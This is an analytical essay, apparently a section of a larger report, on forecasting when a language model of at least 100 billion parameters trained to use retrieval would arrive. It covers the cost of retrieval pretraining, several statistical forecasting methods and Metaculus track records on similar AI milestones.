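The best-known models that search the web are closed, so outsiders can use them but can't download or inspect them. Their developers often describe what the models can do without publishing their sizes. *K2-Horizon* compares its model with three closed ones and leaves their total and active parameter counts blank.

OpenAI's o3 probably met the milestone. OpenAI writes that it post-trained the gpt-oss models with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and that this process taught them to use tools. o3 therefore probably learned to use tools the same way. But the model card gives no parameter count for o3, so it doesn't establish that o3 has at least 100 billion parameters.

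Performance can be an unreliable guide to a closed model's size, as the two gpt-oss models show. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the larger one, yet it scored 98.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition with tools, while the larger model scored 97.9%. Other tests separated them more clearly, including HLE, where the smaller model scored 17.3% with tools. A resolver who guessed size from a single impressive result could easily place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

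These gaps don't affect the answer on the middle reading, because WebGPT came before all of these models and has a published size. They matter more on the strict reading, where the first model to qualify could be a closed one whose developer never described its pretraining.

### Has anyone pretrained a model this large with retrieval?

None of the six confirmed models in the table meets the strict reading, because their developers all describe adding retrieval after pretraining.

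Nvidia's Retro 48B was the largest model pretrained with retrieval when Wang and colleagues published their results in 2024, but it had less than half the required 100 billion parameters. The field moves fast and that result is now old, so it is weak evidence that no larger model exists. Under the strict reading, the question is better left open than answered "not yet".

A developer could also meet the strict milestone just by adding searches to ordinary pretraining text, as in *Search From the Start*, and outsiders might never find out.

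### Why most large models learned retrieval after pretraining

Wang and colleagues name two main obstacles to scaling up RETRO: the size of the retrieval database and the cost of pretraining. Their database held 19 billion chunks of text. To search it quickly, they grouped the chunks into about 4 million clusters and compressed the vectors. The average search then took 4 milliseconds on a server with eight GPUs. To reduce the cost of pretraining, they started from a model that was already pretrained.

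The developers of the search-trained models mostly wrote about the advantages of existing search engines. Nakano and colleagues chose Bing because it was already powerful and covered many up-to-date documents. It also let them concentrate on teaching the model to use a search engine, a task that people do well and a model can imitate. Menick and colleagues valued access to the whole web, convenience and frequent updates. They wanted GopherCite to handle questions that depend on the current date, such as which country won the most medals at the last Winter Olympics.

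Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA write a draft and then check it, instead of reading search results first, partly so they could train it to support its claims without losing the quality and safety gains from its other fine-tuning.

The time needed for retrieval depends heavily on how much of pretraining uses it. SKT pretrained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Searching once for every 64 tokens, as RETRO does, would take about 128 billion searches. At Nvidia's speed of 4 milliseconds per search, these would take about 5,900 days on one server, or 59 days on a hundred. They would probably take longer, since a database of 8.2 trillion tokens would be almost seven times the size of Nvidia's. Using retrieval for only the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining, as Nvidia did, would take one server about 72 days.

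So cost is a good reason not to use retrieval throughout pretraining, but it doesn't explain why more developers haven't added it near the end. Wang and colleagues did this with only 2.58% more GPU hours than an ordinary model needs. OpenAI spent 2.1 million GPU hours training gpt-oss-120b, and 2.58% of that is about 54,000. The comparison is rough because the two models have different designs, but a company that can afford 2.1 million GPU hours can usually afford another 54,000. Other reasons must have mattered too, and the ones below are inferences from the technical record rather than developers' own explanations.

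Pretraining with retrieval doesn't by itself give a model recent information. Nvidia built its database from the model's own pretraining text, which contains nothing written after it was collected. A developer could add newer documents, but would have to keep gathering and indexing them, which search companies already do. Since a chatbot needs web search for recent events anyway, the developer may see little reason to build a second retrieval system into the network.

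Newer models can also read far more text at once. BlenderBot 3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and Shuster and colleagues had to select a few memories to fit. Command R+ can take 128,000 tokens and gpt-oss-120b about 131,000. A 400-word snippet takes up roughly 530 tokens, so the older window holds three snippets and the newer ones about 240. RETRO's separate encoder gave a model extra text without lengthening its main input, but this became less useful once developers could paste the text in.

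The benefits of pretraining with retrieval can also be hard to see when a developer has to decide whether to use it. Before instruction tuning, Nvidia's retrieval model with 2.25 billion parameters clearly beat the ordinary model of the same size on Natural Questions, but the scores of both kinds of model leveled off as the models grew. Wang and colleagues suspected that the large models were bad at following instructions, and the advantage of retrieval reappeared after instruction tuning. A team that tested only the pretrained models could have concluded that the method stopped working at scale.

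There is some evidence that developers lost useful performance by leaving retrieval until later. RA-DIT, a 65-billion-parameter model that learned retrieval only during fine-tuning, scored 3.7 points lower on Natural Questions and 2.9 points lower on TriviaQA than Nvidia's retrieval model with its encoder switched off. The two systems also differ in their original training and their retrievers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when retrieval began.

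Adding retrieval after pretraining is much more flexible, even if pretraining with it gives better results. OpenAI and Meta each had a finished model of 175 billion parameters, and if the fine-tuning had gone badly, they could have started again from the same weights.

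## How could the date have been estimated in advance?

On 1 July 2021, GPT-3 had been public for thirteen months. REALM and RAG had shown that retrieval worked in models with fewer than a billion parameters, but no developer had announced a model of 100 billion parameters trained to use retrieval. WebGPT would appear in mid-December, but few people outside OpenAI could have known that.

A forecaster in that position could have estimated the date from the time already elapsed, the number of large models developers were releasing, the delays of earlier techniques, or the growth of retrieval models. Each method takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The estimates range from December 2021 to early 2025, depending on the method and its inputs.

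### Time since GPT-3

The crudest method uses only the length of the wait. If T months have passed without the event, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next t months is

P(none in t months) = T / (T + t)

Counting from GPT-3's release gives T = 13 months. The chance of no event in the six months to the end of 2021 is 13/19, or 68%, so the chance of the milestone is 32%. That chance reaches 50% after 13 months, at the start of August 2022. The distribution has a very long tail, with a 10% chance that the wait lasts beyond April 2031.

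The formula assumes that events arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ per month, and that the forecaster has almost no idea what λ is. With a known rate, the chance of no event in t months would be e^(−λt). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, start from a prior for λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time. With no events on record, that prior gives no usable answer, so they in effect add one "virtual success", as if the event had already happened once. After T empty months, λ then has the probability density T·e^(−λT), which averages one event every T months. Averaging over all possible rates gives the formula:

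∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

Their article came out a year too late for this forecaster to use, but it fixes a problem in a much older method, Laplace's rule of succession. The rule gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one, so the forecast depends on what counts as a trial. If the 13 months since GPT-3 are one trial, the chance of the milestone in the next 13 months is 33%. If they are 13 monthly trials, it is 48%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches the 50% given by the formula above.

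The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same formula in 1993 as a rule for predicting how long anything will last from its present age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed and concludes that people should use it only for things with no identifiable time scale. One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning again by 2005, the year they did win. Assuming one chance in 30 each season would have given 26%.

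Large language models also have identifiable time scales. Several new ones appear each year, and fine-tuning one to search can take days. By Caves's standard, a forecaster who knew this shouldn't have relied on the formula.

The virtual success causes a further problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it makes the rule too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had dealt with this problem in March 2021, so his solution was available in July. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence, and objected that Laplace's rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance of success. He lets the forecaster choose that chance instead. If it is 1/X per month, and one virtual success is kept, the chance of no event in the next t months becomes

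P(none in t months) = (X − 1 + T) / (X − 1 + T + t)

If a forecaster gave the milestone a 1-in-25 chance of happening in the first month after GPT-3, which implies even odds within two years, X would be 25. The chance by the end of 2021 would then fall from 32% to 14%, and the median would move from August 2022 to August 2024. Thirteen months without the event is weak evidence, so the result depends mostly on the choice of X. In Davidson's own forecast, too, the first-trial probability mattered more than any other input.

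### Counting large models

Months are a poor measure of opportunity, because the milestone depends on someone training a large model. If developers produce N models of at least 100 billion parameters a year, and train a share q of them to use retrieval, the expected number of qualifying models is Nq a year. Assuming that they arrive independently, the chance of at least one within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−Nqt)

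The forecaster could count N from published papers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3 in May 2020, Google's GShard with 600 billion parameters in June 2020, and the Chinese CPM-2 with 198 billion in June 2021. It lists Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, at 13 billion parameters, which is the size of the largest version the public could download. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the full model at 200 billion. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2021 with over a trillion parameters, brings the count to five in 13 months. Three of the five came out in the first half of 2021, a pace of six a year.

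The share q is a guess. With N = 6 and q = 0.1, the chance is 26% by the end of 2021 and 45% within a year, and the median date is late August 2022. That is close to the elapsed-time result, but only by coincidence. The table shows the chance within one year for other values.

| Large models per year | q = 0.02 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (dense models only) | 4% | 18% | 45% |
| 6 (pace of early 2021) | 11% | 45% | 83% |
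| 12 (twice that pace) | 21% | 70% | 97% |

None of the five models had used retrieval, which is some evidence that q was low. If every value of q had seemed equally likely before GPT-3, the chance that none of the next six models would use retrieval was 6/12, so the forecast for the year would be 50%. This assumption has the fault Davidson identified, because it gives the first model a 50% chance of using retrieval.

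The forecaster could instead start with equal weights on q = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. These values give the observed run of five models without retrieval a probability of 90%, 59% and 17%, which shifts the weights to 54%, 36% and 10%. The chance for the year is then 31%.

Developers went on to produce large models much faster than in early 2021. Zhao and colleagues list 12 models above 100 billion parameters from July 2021 to June 2022, and two of them, WebGPT and LaMDA, were trained to use retrieval. So Nq was about 2 for that year, more than three times the forecast of 0.6. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that the growth continued, with 21 models from 2022 and 42 from 2023 above their threshold for training compute. A forecaster who had expected N to start at six a year and double annually would have put the one-year chance at 58%.

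Nine of the 12 models counted were newly pretrained, while WebGPT, Google's FLAN and OpenAI's InstructGPT were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones. WebGPT started from GPT-3, so the large model that would meet the milestone already existed on 1 July 2021. Under the middle reading, N should therefore count training projects, including new work on old models. Under the strict reading, fine-tuning doesn't count, and q should be much smaller because changing a pretraining run is costly and risky.

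The assumption of independence is also doubtful. LaMDA and GopherCite followed WebGPT within about three months. At a rate of 0.6 a year, the chance of two or more further models in that time is about 1%. The true rate was probably higher, but the developers were also working from the same research and had finished their large models at about the same time.

### How long earlier techniques took

Another method is to look at how long other techniques took to go from a first small demonstration to a model of 100 billion parameters. The table lists seven cases as they stood on 1 July 2021. The date for human feedback comes from Zhao and colleagues.

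| Technique | First small demonstration | First use at 100 billion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a Transformer to predict the next word | GPT, June 2018 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 23 |
| Doing tasks from a prompt alone | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 15 |
| Training a Transformer to fill in blanks | BERT, October 2018 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | a fine-tuned GPT-2, January 2020 | none yet | 18 so far |
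| Looking up next words in a datastore | kNN-LM, November 2019 | none yet | 20 so far |
| Memory tables with product keys | *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, July 2019 | none yet | 24 so far |
| Pretraining with two-way recurrent networks | ELMo, February 2018 | none yet | 41 so far |

ELMo is the clearest failure. Researchers largely abandoned its type of network for the Transformer soon after its release, so a version above 100 billion parameters was unlikely ever to appear.

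The three successes alone give an average delay of about 22 months. REALM was published in February 2020, so adding that delay gives December 2021, when WebGPT appeared. The match is luck, because the method is biased. It leaves out techniques that are taking a long time to reach 100 billion parameters and those that never will.

A simple correction is to divide the number of successes by the total months of waiting, including unfinished waits. The waits totaled 65 months for the successes and 103 months for the other four techniques.

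| | Successes only | All seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per month of waiting | 3/65 = 4.6% | 3/168 = 1.8% |
| Chance by the end of 2021 | 24% | 10% |
| Chance within a year | 43% | 19% |
| Median date | October 2022 | September 2024 |

Choosing only successes more than doubles the chance within a year and brings the median forward by almost two years.

The corrected figures assume that a technique is as likely to reach 100 billion parameters in its second month as in its twenty-third, which is implausible. Comparing techniques of the same age avoids this assumption. On 1 July 2021, REALM was 17 months old. Four of the techniques in the table had been followed for at least 23 months, and one of them reached 100 billion parameters at that age. Two had been followed for at least 27 months, and one reached it then. The chance of not having reached the milestone by 27 months would therefore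 be 3/4 × 1/2, or 38%, which puts the chance of reaching it by May 2022 at 62%. The constant rate gives 16% by the same month. Seven cases are far too few to choose between these estimates, and two of the three successes are the same model, GPT-3.

Part of these delays was also the wait for anyone to build a Transformer of this size, which ended with GPT-3. Filling in blanks took 27 months to get from BERT to the Switch Transformer, but only eight of those months came after GPT-3. This suggests that retrieval would be adopted faster than the earlier techniques.

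There was also reason to expect a later date. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that many notable models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, many had more than 70 billion, and very few were in between. Most of the language models above the gap were notable for setting records in generating text. The models notable for a new algorithm, including RETRO, were all below it. The classification is rough, since the researchers based it on quick readings of abstracts, but it fits an ordinary economic pattern of trying new ideas where failure costs less. They add that training a model with more than about 20 billion parameters generally means splitting it across several machines, which takes a lot of extra engineering.

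Two of the four unfinished cases later reached 100 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did so after 23 months, in WebGPT itself, and memory tables did so in December 2024, after almost five and a half years. The other two techniques apparently never reached that size.

### Extending the size trend

Under the strict reading, the forecaster could plot the size of the largest model pretrained with retrieval and extend the line. In July 2021 this was barely possible, because REALM was the only clear point. The next came on 8 December 2021, when DeepMind published *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. The calculation below therefore assumes a forecast made in December 2021, later than the others and only days before WebGPT came out.

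REALM had 0.33 billion parameters and RETRO had 7.5 billion, 22 months later. On a logarithmic scale, the monthly growth is

g = log₁₀(7.5 / 0.33) / 22 = 0.062

This means that size grew by a factor of about 5.5 a year, or doubled every five months. The time from RETRO to 100 billion parameters is then

t = log₁₀(100 / 7.5) / g ≈ 18 months

which gives June 2023.

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no measure of the error. To check the slope, we can compare it with the growth rates found by Villalobos and colleagues. Notable models of all kinds grew about eightfold a year from 2018 to 2022, while those below the gap grew about threefold and those above it showed no trend. The growth rate from REALM to RETRO lies between the first two rates. Someone with only the REALM point could have used these rates to estimate a date of November 2022 at the faster rate or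 early 2025 at the slower. The published rates use data up to 2022, but some of the same researchers had released parameter counts in June 2021, from which a forecaster could have estimated rough rates.

The line that reached 100 billion parameters in June 2023 soon proved too high. It implied a model of about 23 billion parameters by August 2022, when Meta's Atlas had 11 billion, and one of 73 billion by April 2023, when a new RETRO-style model had 9.5 billion. Wang and colleagues introduced Retro 48B in October 2023, four months after the line had passed 100 billion.

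Refitting the line through just RETRO and Retro 48B gives slower growth, a factor of 2.7 a year, and moves the date to about July 2024. That rate is close to the threefold growth that Villalobos and colleagues found for ordinary models below the gap. A least-squares fit through all three models gives the end of February 2024.

Under the middle reading, June 2023 is 18 months too late and July 2024 is two years and seven months too late. Under the strict reading, no known model of that size had qualified by either date.

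Extrapolating the trend line assumes that developers would keep wanting larger retrieval models, but DeepMind had presented RETRO as an alternative to models with over 100 billion parameters. It also assumes steady growth, but the size of large models has tended to jump, as it did with GPT-3. Retro 48B was five times the size of the model from six months before because Wang and colleagues started from an already trained model. Any developer with a trained model of 175 billion parameters could have passed the threshold the same way, in one step at any time, and a trend line would not have predicted it.

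### Combining the estimates

Forecasters often average several models when they can't tell which is best. Davidson's central forecast gives 30% weight each to models that count years, researcher-years and computing, and 10% to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is impossible. He sets these weights by intuition, then adjusts them by how well each model predicted the lack of success so far. A plain average is enough for the retrieval milestone.

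Each reading needs its own average. The basic elapsed-time formula gives 32% for both the strict and middle readings because it doesn't depend on what the milestone is. The same figure for both is hard to accept, since the strict reading requires more. Davidson's version, with one chance in 25 for the first month, suits the strict reading better. The arrival-rate estimate can use a lower q for the same reason. The delays of earlier techniques don't distinguish between the readings, and the size trend gives a date but no probability.

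| Chance by the end of 2021 | Strict | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 14% | 32% |
| Arrival rate, with six models a year | 6% (q = 0.02) | 26% (q = 0.1) |
| Delays, all seven cases | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 23% |

Under the loose reading, the milestone had almost certainly been reached already. OpenAI had been giving developers access to GPT-3 since mid-2020, and any of them could paste retrieved text into a prompt. A 95% probability leaves some room for a resolver who demands a published example.

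These numbers still aren't a forecast for a question that fails to say which reading applies. That takes a second average, over the readings themselves:

P(yes) = w_strict · P_strict + w_middle · P_middle + w_loose · P_loose

Each weight w is the chance that the resolver will adopt that reading. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the forecast is 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 23% + 0.2 × 95%, or about 34%. The loose reading contributes more than half of that, even though it has the smallest weight.

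Changing the assumptions about technology has little effect on this figure. Doubling q for the middle reading, from 0.1 to 0.2, raises the overall forecast by about 3 points, whereas moving 20 points of weight from the middle reading to the loose one raises it by 14.

A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.22 here. Someone told in advance which reading the resolver would use, but nothing more about the technology, would report 10%, 23% or 95%, depending on the reading, and expect an average score of 0.125.

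A forecaster might instead know exactly which models will appear by the end of the year, but not how the resolver will read the question. There is a 10% chance that a model will meet the strict reading, which would make the answer yes on every reading. There is a 13% chance that a model will meet the middle reading but not the strict one, and this forecaster would then say 70%. There is a 72% chance that only the loose reading will be met, and the forecast would then be 20%. In the remaining 5% of cases, the answer is no on every reading. The forecaster's expected score is 0.143. With these weights, knowing how the resolver would read one phrase was worth slightly more than knowing exactly which models would appear in the next six months.

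The result depends on the weights. If the criteria had specified the middle reading, only the technology would have been uncertain, and the forecast would have been 23%. WebGPT would then have resolved the question as yes, giving the forecast a poor Brier score of 0.59. That one outcome can't show that the estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 23% chance happen nearly a quarter of the time.

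If the question asks for a date, mixing the readings with the same methods and weights gives a combined chance that reaches 50% around the end of 2022. That is a year after WebGPT met the middle reading, and the strict reading has no known date. A forecaster who reported only this median would have named a date when no reading was expected to be met. Giving a separate date for each reading, along with the weights, would have been much more informative.

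## How accurate have forecasts of similar milestones been?

No forecasting platform seems to have asked about trained retrieval in large models, so the best evidence of how well people would have predicted it comes from similar questions. The closest is *When will a language model with at least 100B parameters be open* (isinlor, 2020), which opened on Metaculus on 31 July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. It asked when a developer would release such a model as open source, with commercial use allowed. Like the retrieval milestone, it set a threshold of 100 billion parameters and required a developer to do something specific with a model of that size. Fifty-six people forecast a date, and the community prediction was 8 December 2021. The question resolved to 23 June 2022, about six and a half months after the predicted date.

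Forecasting on the question closed on 30 March 2021. At that point, the community expected a wait of just over 8 months, but the actual wait was nearly 15, about 1.8 times as long. The elapsed-time formula, which uses no knowledge of language models, would have done slightly better. GPT-3 was ten months old, so the formula's median was another ten months away, at the end of January 2022, which was five months too early. But one case can't show which method is better, and even a good median should be too early half the time.

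The resolution date points to YaLM 100B, a model from the Russian search company Yandex. The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* quotes the company's claim that no larger GPT-like model was available with a license for commercial use. Yandex uploaded the description on 23 June and the weights on 26 June, according to the file history of its *yalm-100b* (2022) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The match is an inference from the dates, but the obvious alternatives fit worse. Meta had offered its 175-billion-parameter model only to researchers, and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM came out on 12 July, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022).

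Yandex's *YaLM 100B* gives the model's size as 100 billion parameters, so it only just qualified, but a slightly higher threshold would probably have delayed the milestone by less than three weeks, until BLOOM's release.

OpenAI and Google had both trained models above the threshold before forecasting closed. It was uncertain whether anyone would make such a model freely available, and a third company did.

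### Other questions about individual milestones

Metaculus' *Will Google or DeepMind release a public interface* (2022) asked whether either company would open a large language model to the public before April 2023. The outcome also depended on willingness to release a model, since Google already had LaMDA but had kept it from the public. The question opened on 26 December 2022, and its 107 forecasters put the chance of a release at 51%. It resolved yes on 21 March 2023, the day Google began giving the public access to its chatbot Bard. The forecast's Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

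Forecasts on three other Metaculus questions look much more impressive. Forecasters gave a 98% chance that large language models would become the state of the art in machine translation (*Will large language models become the state of the art*, 2023) and a 99% chance that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be downloadable before 2025 (*Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable*, 2023). Both questions resolved yes. Forecasters also gave a 1% chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would leak before 2023 (Metaculus, 2022), and the weights did not leak.

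These are the forecasts that Metaculus displays after a question has ended, and by then the answer may be nearly obvious. The platform's baseline score corrects for this by averaging over the life of the question. At each moment a yes-or-no forecast earns

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability on the eventual outcome. Saying 50% throughout earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The community scored 35.3 on the GPT-4 question, about what a constant forecast of 64% would earn. It scored 72.6 on the leak, equivalent to a constant 83% on "no". The community was right both times, but with much less confidence than 99% suggests.

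The same caution applies to a question about the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most large language models since. In *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, Matthew_Barnett asked in July 2020 whether transformers would still lead language modeling in December 2025. The Metaculus community put the chance at 85% in October 2024, 87% in January 2025, and 94% by 3 November, four weeks before the deadline, with 66 forecasters. A forecast from 2020 or 2021 would be much better evidence of how well people predict architectures five years ahead.

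The technical evidence strongly supports a yes, though this is a judgment about the evidence, not Metaculus' recorded resolution. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes transformer-based models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, as still the state of the art for text and code. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey that found no other kind of model in the top ten on any major benchmark. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi et al., June 2026), a paper about possible replacements for transformers, still describes them as dominant.

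| Question | Forecasters | Displayed forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model of 100 billion parameters, commercial use allowed | 56 | 8 December 2021 | 23 June 2022 |
| Public interface from Google or DeepMind before April 2023 | 107 | 51% | yes |
| Leak of OPT-175B before 2023 | 57 | 1% | no |
| Language models lead machine translation in 2023 | 45 | 98% | yes |
| Downloadable equal of GPT-4 before 2025 | 107 | 99% | yes |
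| Transformers lead language modeling in December 2025 | 66 | 94% | yes, on the technical evidence |

### Did RETRO break a forecast about clever ideas?

Retrieval was a test of an informal forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a published discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he had argued that AI would improve fairly smoothly, without sudden jumps from single discoveries. He wrote that he would be "surprised if a clever innovation does more good than spending 4x more compute".

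On 8 December 2021, DeepMind announced RETRO and Gopher together in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). A longer DeepMind report claimed that retrieval had matched GPT-3 at language modeling with less than a tenth of the training compute. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked in *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* (2021) whether a tenfold saving was a bigger jump than Christiano had thought plausible.

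Christiano replied that his remark was about innovations several years in the future. He expected that smaller jumps would surprise him as spending grew, because companies would put hundreds of millions of dollars or more into improving their models and would already have found the easy gains. Doubling a model's quality might then cost $100 million, compared with his rough guess of $10 million in 2021.

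He also questioned how much the tenfold figure meant. He wasn't surprised that looking up relevant text helped a model predict text and answer factual questions. But he expected a much smaller benefit in practical applications, because people building those applications would already find some way to give the model relevant information. After another reader, Veedrac, pointed out the leakage in RETRO's tests, Christiano added that copying nearly identical text would be even less useful in practice.

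Another participant objected that ideas had often beaten scale. On a test of commonsense questions, DeBERTaV3, with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, while a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 73.0%. Christiano answered a similar comparison, involving an earlier DeBERTa model, by saying that the proper baseline was the best previous result, not a much larger model that nobody had optimized for the test. He added that he meant single ideas, since the combined effect of all ideas was obviously greater than fourfold.

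Later evidence mostly supports his point about applications. Nvidia's retrieval models roughly matched the perplexity of ordinary models four times their size. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters when the amount of text is fixed, so this is close to the fourfold gain he had named. But when both kinds of model received the same passages, the retrieval models scored only about two points higher on Natural Questions. Developers of large models supplied information through search, much as he had predicted.

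Christiano's broader forecast is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, software progress usually means needing less compute to reach the same capabilities. The size of a gain therefore depends on which capabilities someone measures, and Christiano named neither a test nor a deadline. RETRO also can't count against his forecast, because he was predicting later innovations. Its limited adoption might mean that companies correctly saw little benefit, or that they missed a cheap improvement.

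Christiano was less accurate about mathematics. A reader cited an estimate that models would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and expected many improvements of a thousandfold or more over such projections. Christiano doubted that gains of that size would appear once large communities were working on mathematics. Language models have since passed 40% with a tiny fraction of that many parameters. The gain came from many changes in data and training, so it doesn't refute his claim about single ideas, but the reader was right that the projection would be far off.

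### Scores over many questions

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions. The 64 yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the community prediction's average Brier score was 0.207. That is roughly equivalent to always giving the correct answer a 55% probability, compared with 67% for questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, scored better, at 0.182.

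A critic had called the community's performance on AI questions close to chance, based on its score of 0.237 on a smaller set of them. Metaculus answered that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on truly uncertain questions. In its simulations, a community whose probabilities were all correct scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 is therefore compatible with good judgment on hard questions but doesn't prove good judgment.

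The other 88 questions asked for a quantity or a date. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast as a yes-or-no forecast for every possible cutoff and averages the Brier scores. With the allowed range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, y is the true answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at or above y and 0 otherwise. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the answer lands in the middle and 0.333 if it lands at either end. Such a forecast averaged 0.172 on these questions, and the community averaged 0.096, an improvement of 44%. On the yes-or-no questions, the community improved on always forecasting 50% by only 17%.

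Prieto (2023) reported a less favorable result in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, his analysis of a prize tournament that his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The average logarithmic score was 0.701 when forecasting closed, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities and dates on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the range scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts scored higher.

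The two studies overlap but used different questions and scores. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast puts at the true answer, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution. A few confident misses can therefore pull down the logarithmic score while barely affecting the CRPS.

Prieto also checked whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the true answer fell. For example, if the community gives a 90% chance that the best test score will be below 80, and the result is 80, the answer falls at the 90th percentile. If forecasters are unbiased, the true answers should be spread evenly over the percentiles.

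Over the whole tournament, they did. But benchmark results tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of new research papers tended to be lower. Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could easily explain the difference. When forecasters expected too much, they often missed by a lot, and the true answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

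Prieto doubted that all these measures reflect AI progress. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, some of which had no graphics processors, the chips used to train most large models. Another counted new papers over six months, a number that may depend largely on conference deadlines. He also found no link between accuracy and either the length of the forecast or the number of forecasters.

An older study, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, is closer in form to the retrieval question because it included 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. According to Prieto, the study covered 64 resolved questions in all and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The later finding on benchmarks was the opposite.

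The most recent evidence of underestimation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

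The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and said its earlier study had found the same on three other benchmarks, including MATH. But a reader pointed out that the programming set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counted the best score from any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The forecast was still too low for the question as written, but the test is too small to measure how far the experts had misjudged the models' ability.

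*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts on a broader measure that will soon resolve. Participants predicted the longest software task, in human working time, that AI will complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, while AI could handle tasks of 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark progress. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025 and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 predictions. Without probabilities, those totals are weak evidence of accuracy, since anyone can raise their hit rate by predicting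 easier things.

### Why architecture milestones may behave differently

Developers compete on well-known benchmarks, and a question about the best score counts the highest result any of them achieves. An architecture milestone is met only if at least one developer chooses a particular design, and a company that could easily build it may prefer to spend the money on something else. The same applies to very large models, such as those with 100 trillion parameters.

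A forecaster can estimate the two parts separately:

P(milestone) = P(someone can do it) × P(someone chooses to, if they can)

If there is a 95% chance that the technology will be ready by the deadline, but only a 30% chance that anyone able to use it will do so, the forecast is about 29%, though someone who studied only the technology might say 95%.

The open-model and Google questions were mostly about the second part. The strict reading of the retrieval milestone is too, since Nvidia's work suggests that a large developer could add retrieval late in pretraining at modest cost.

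Alternatives to the transformer also exist and work, yet transformers remain dominant. Hartl and colleagues compared three designs that avoid the heavy computation that attention requires on long texts, xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and found that xLSTM performed best overall. In Manifold's play-money market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader bet on transformers because companies seemed unlikely to fund a large training run on a new architecture. The price was 97% in mid-December 2025.

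But developers' choices can also make a milestone arrive earlier. OpenAI already had GPT-3, so it could meet the middle reading by fine-tuning, and WebGPT appeared in a period when the milestone had only a 23% chance of being met, according to the estimates above. New architectures also sometimes spread quickly. The State of AI Report predicted in 2020 that attention-based networks would take over computer vision, and counts this among its best predictions.

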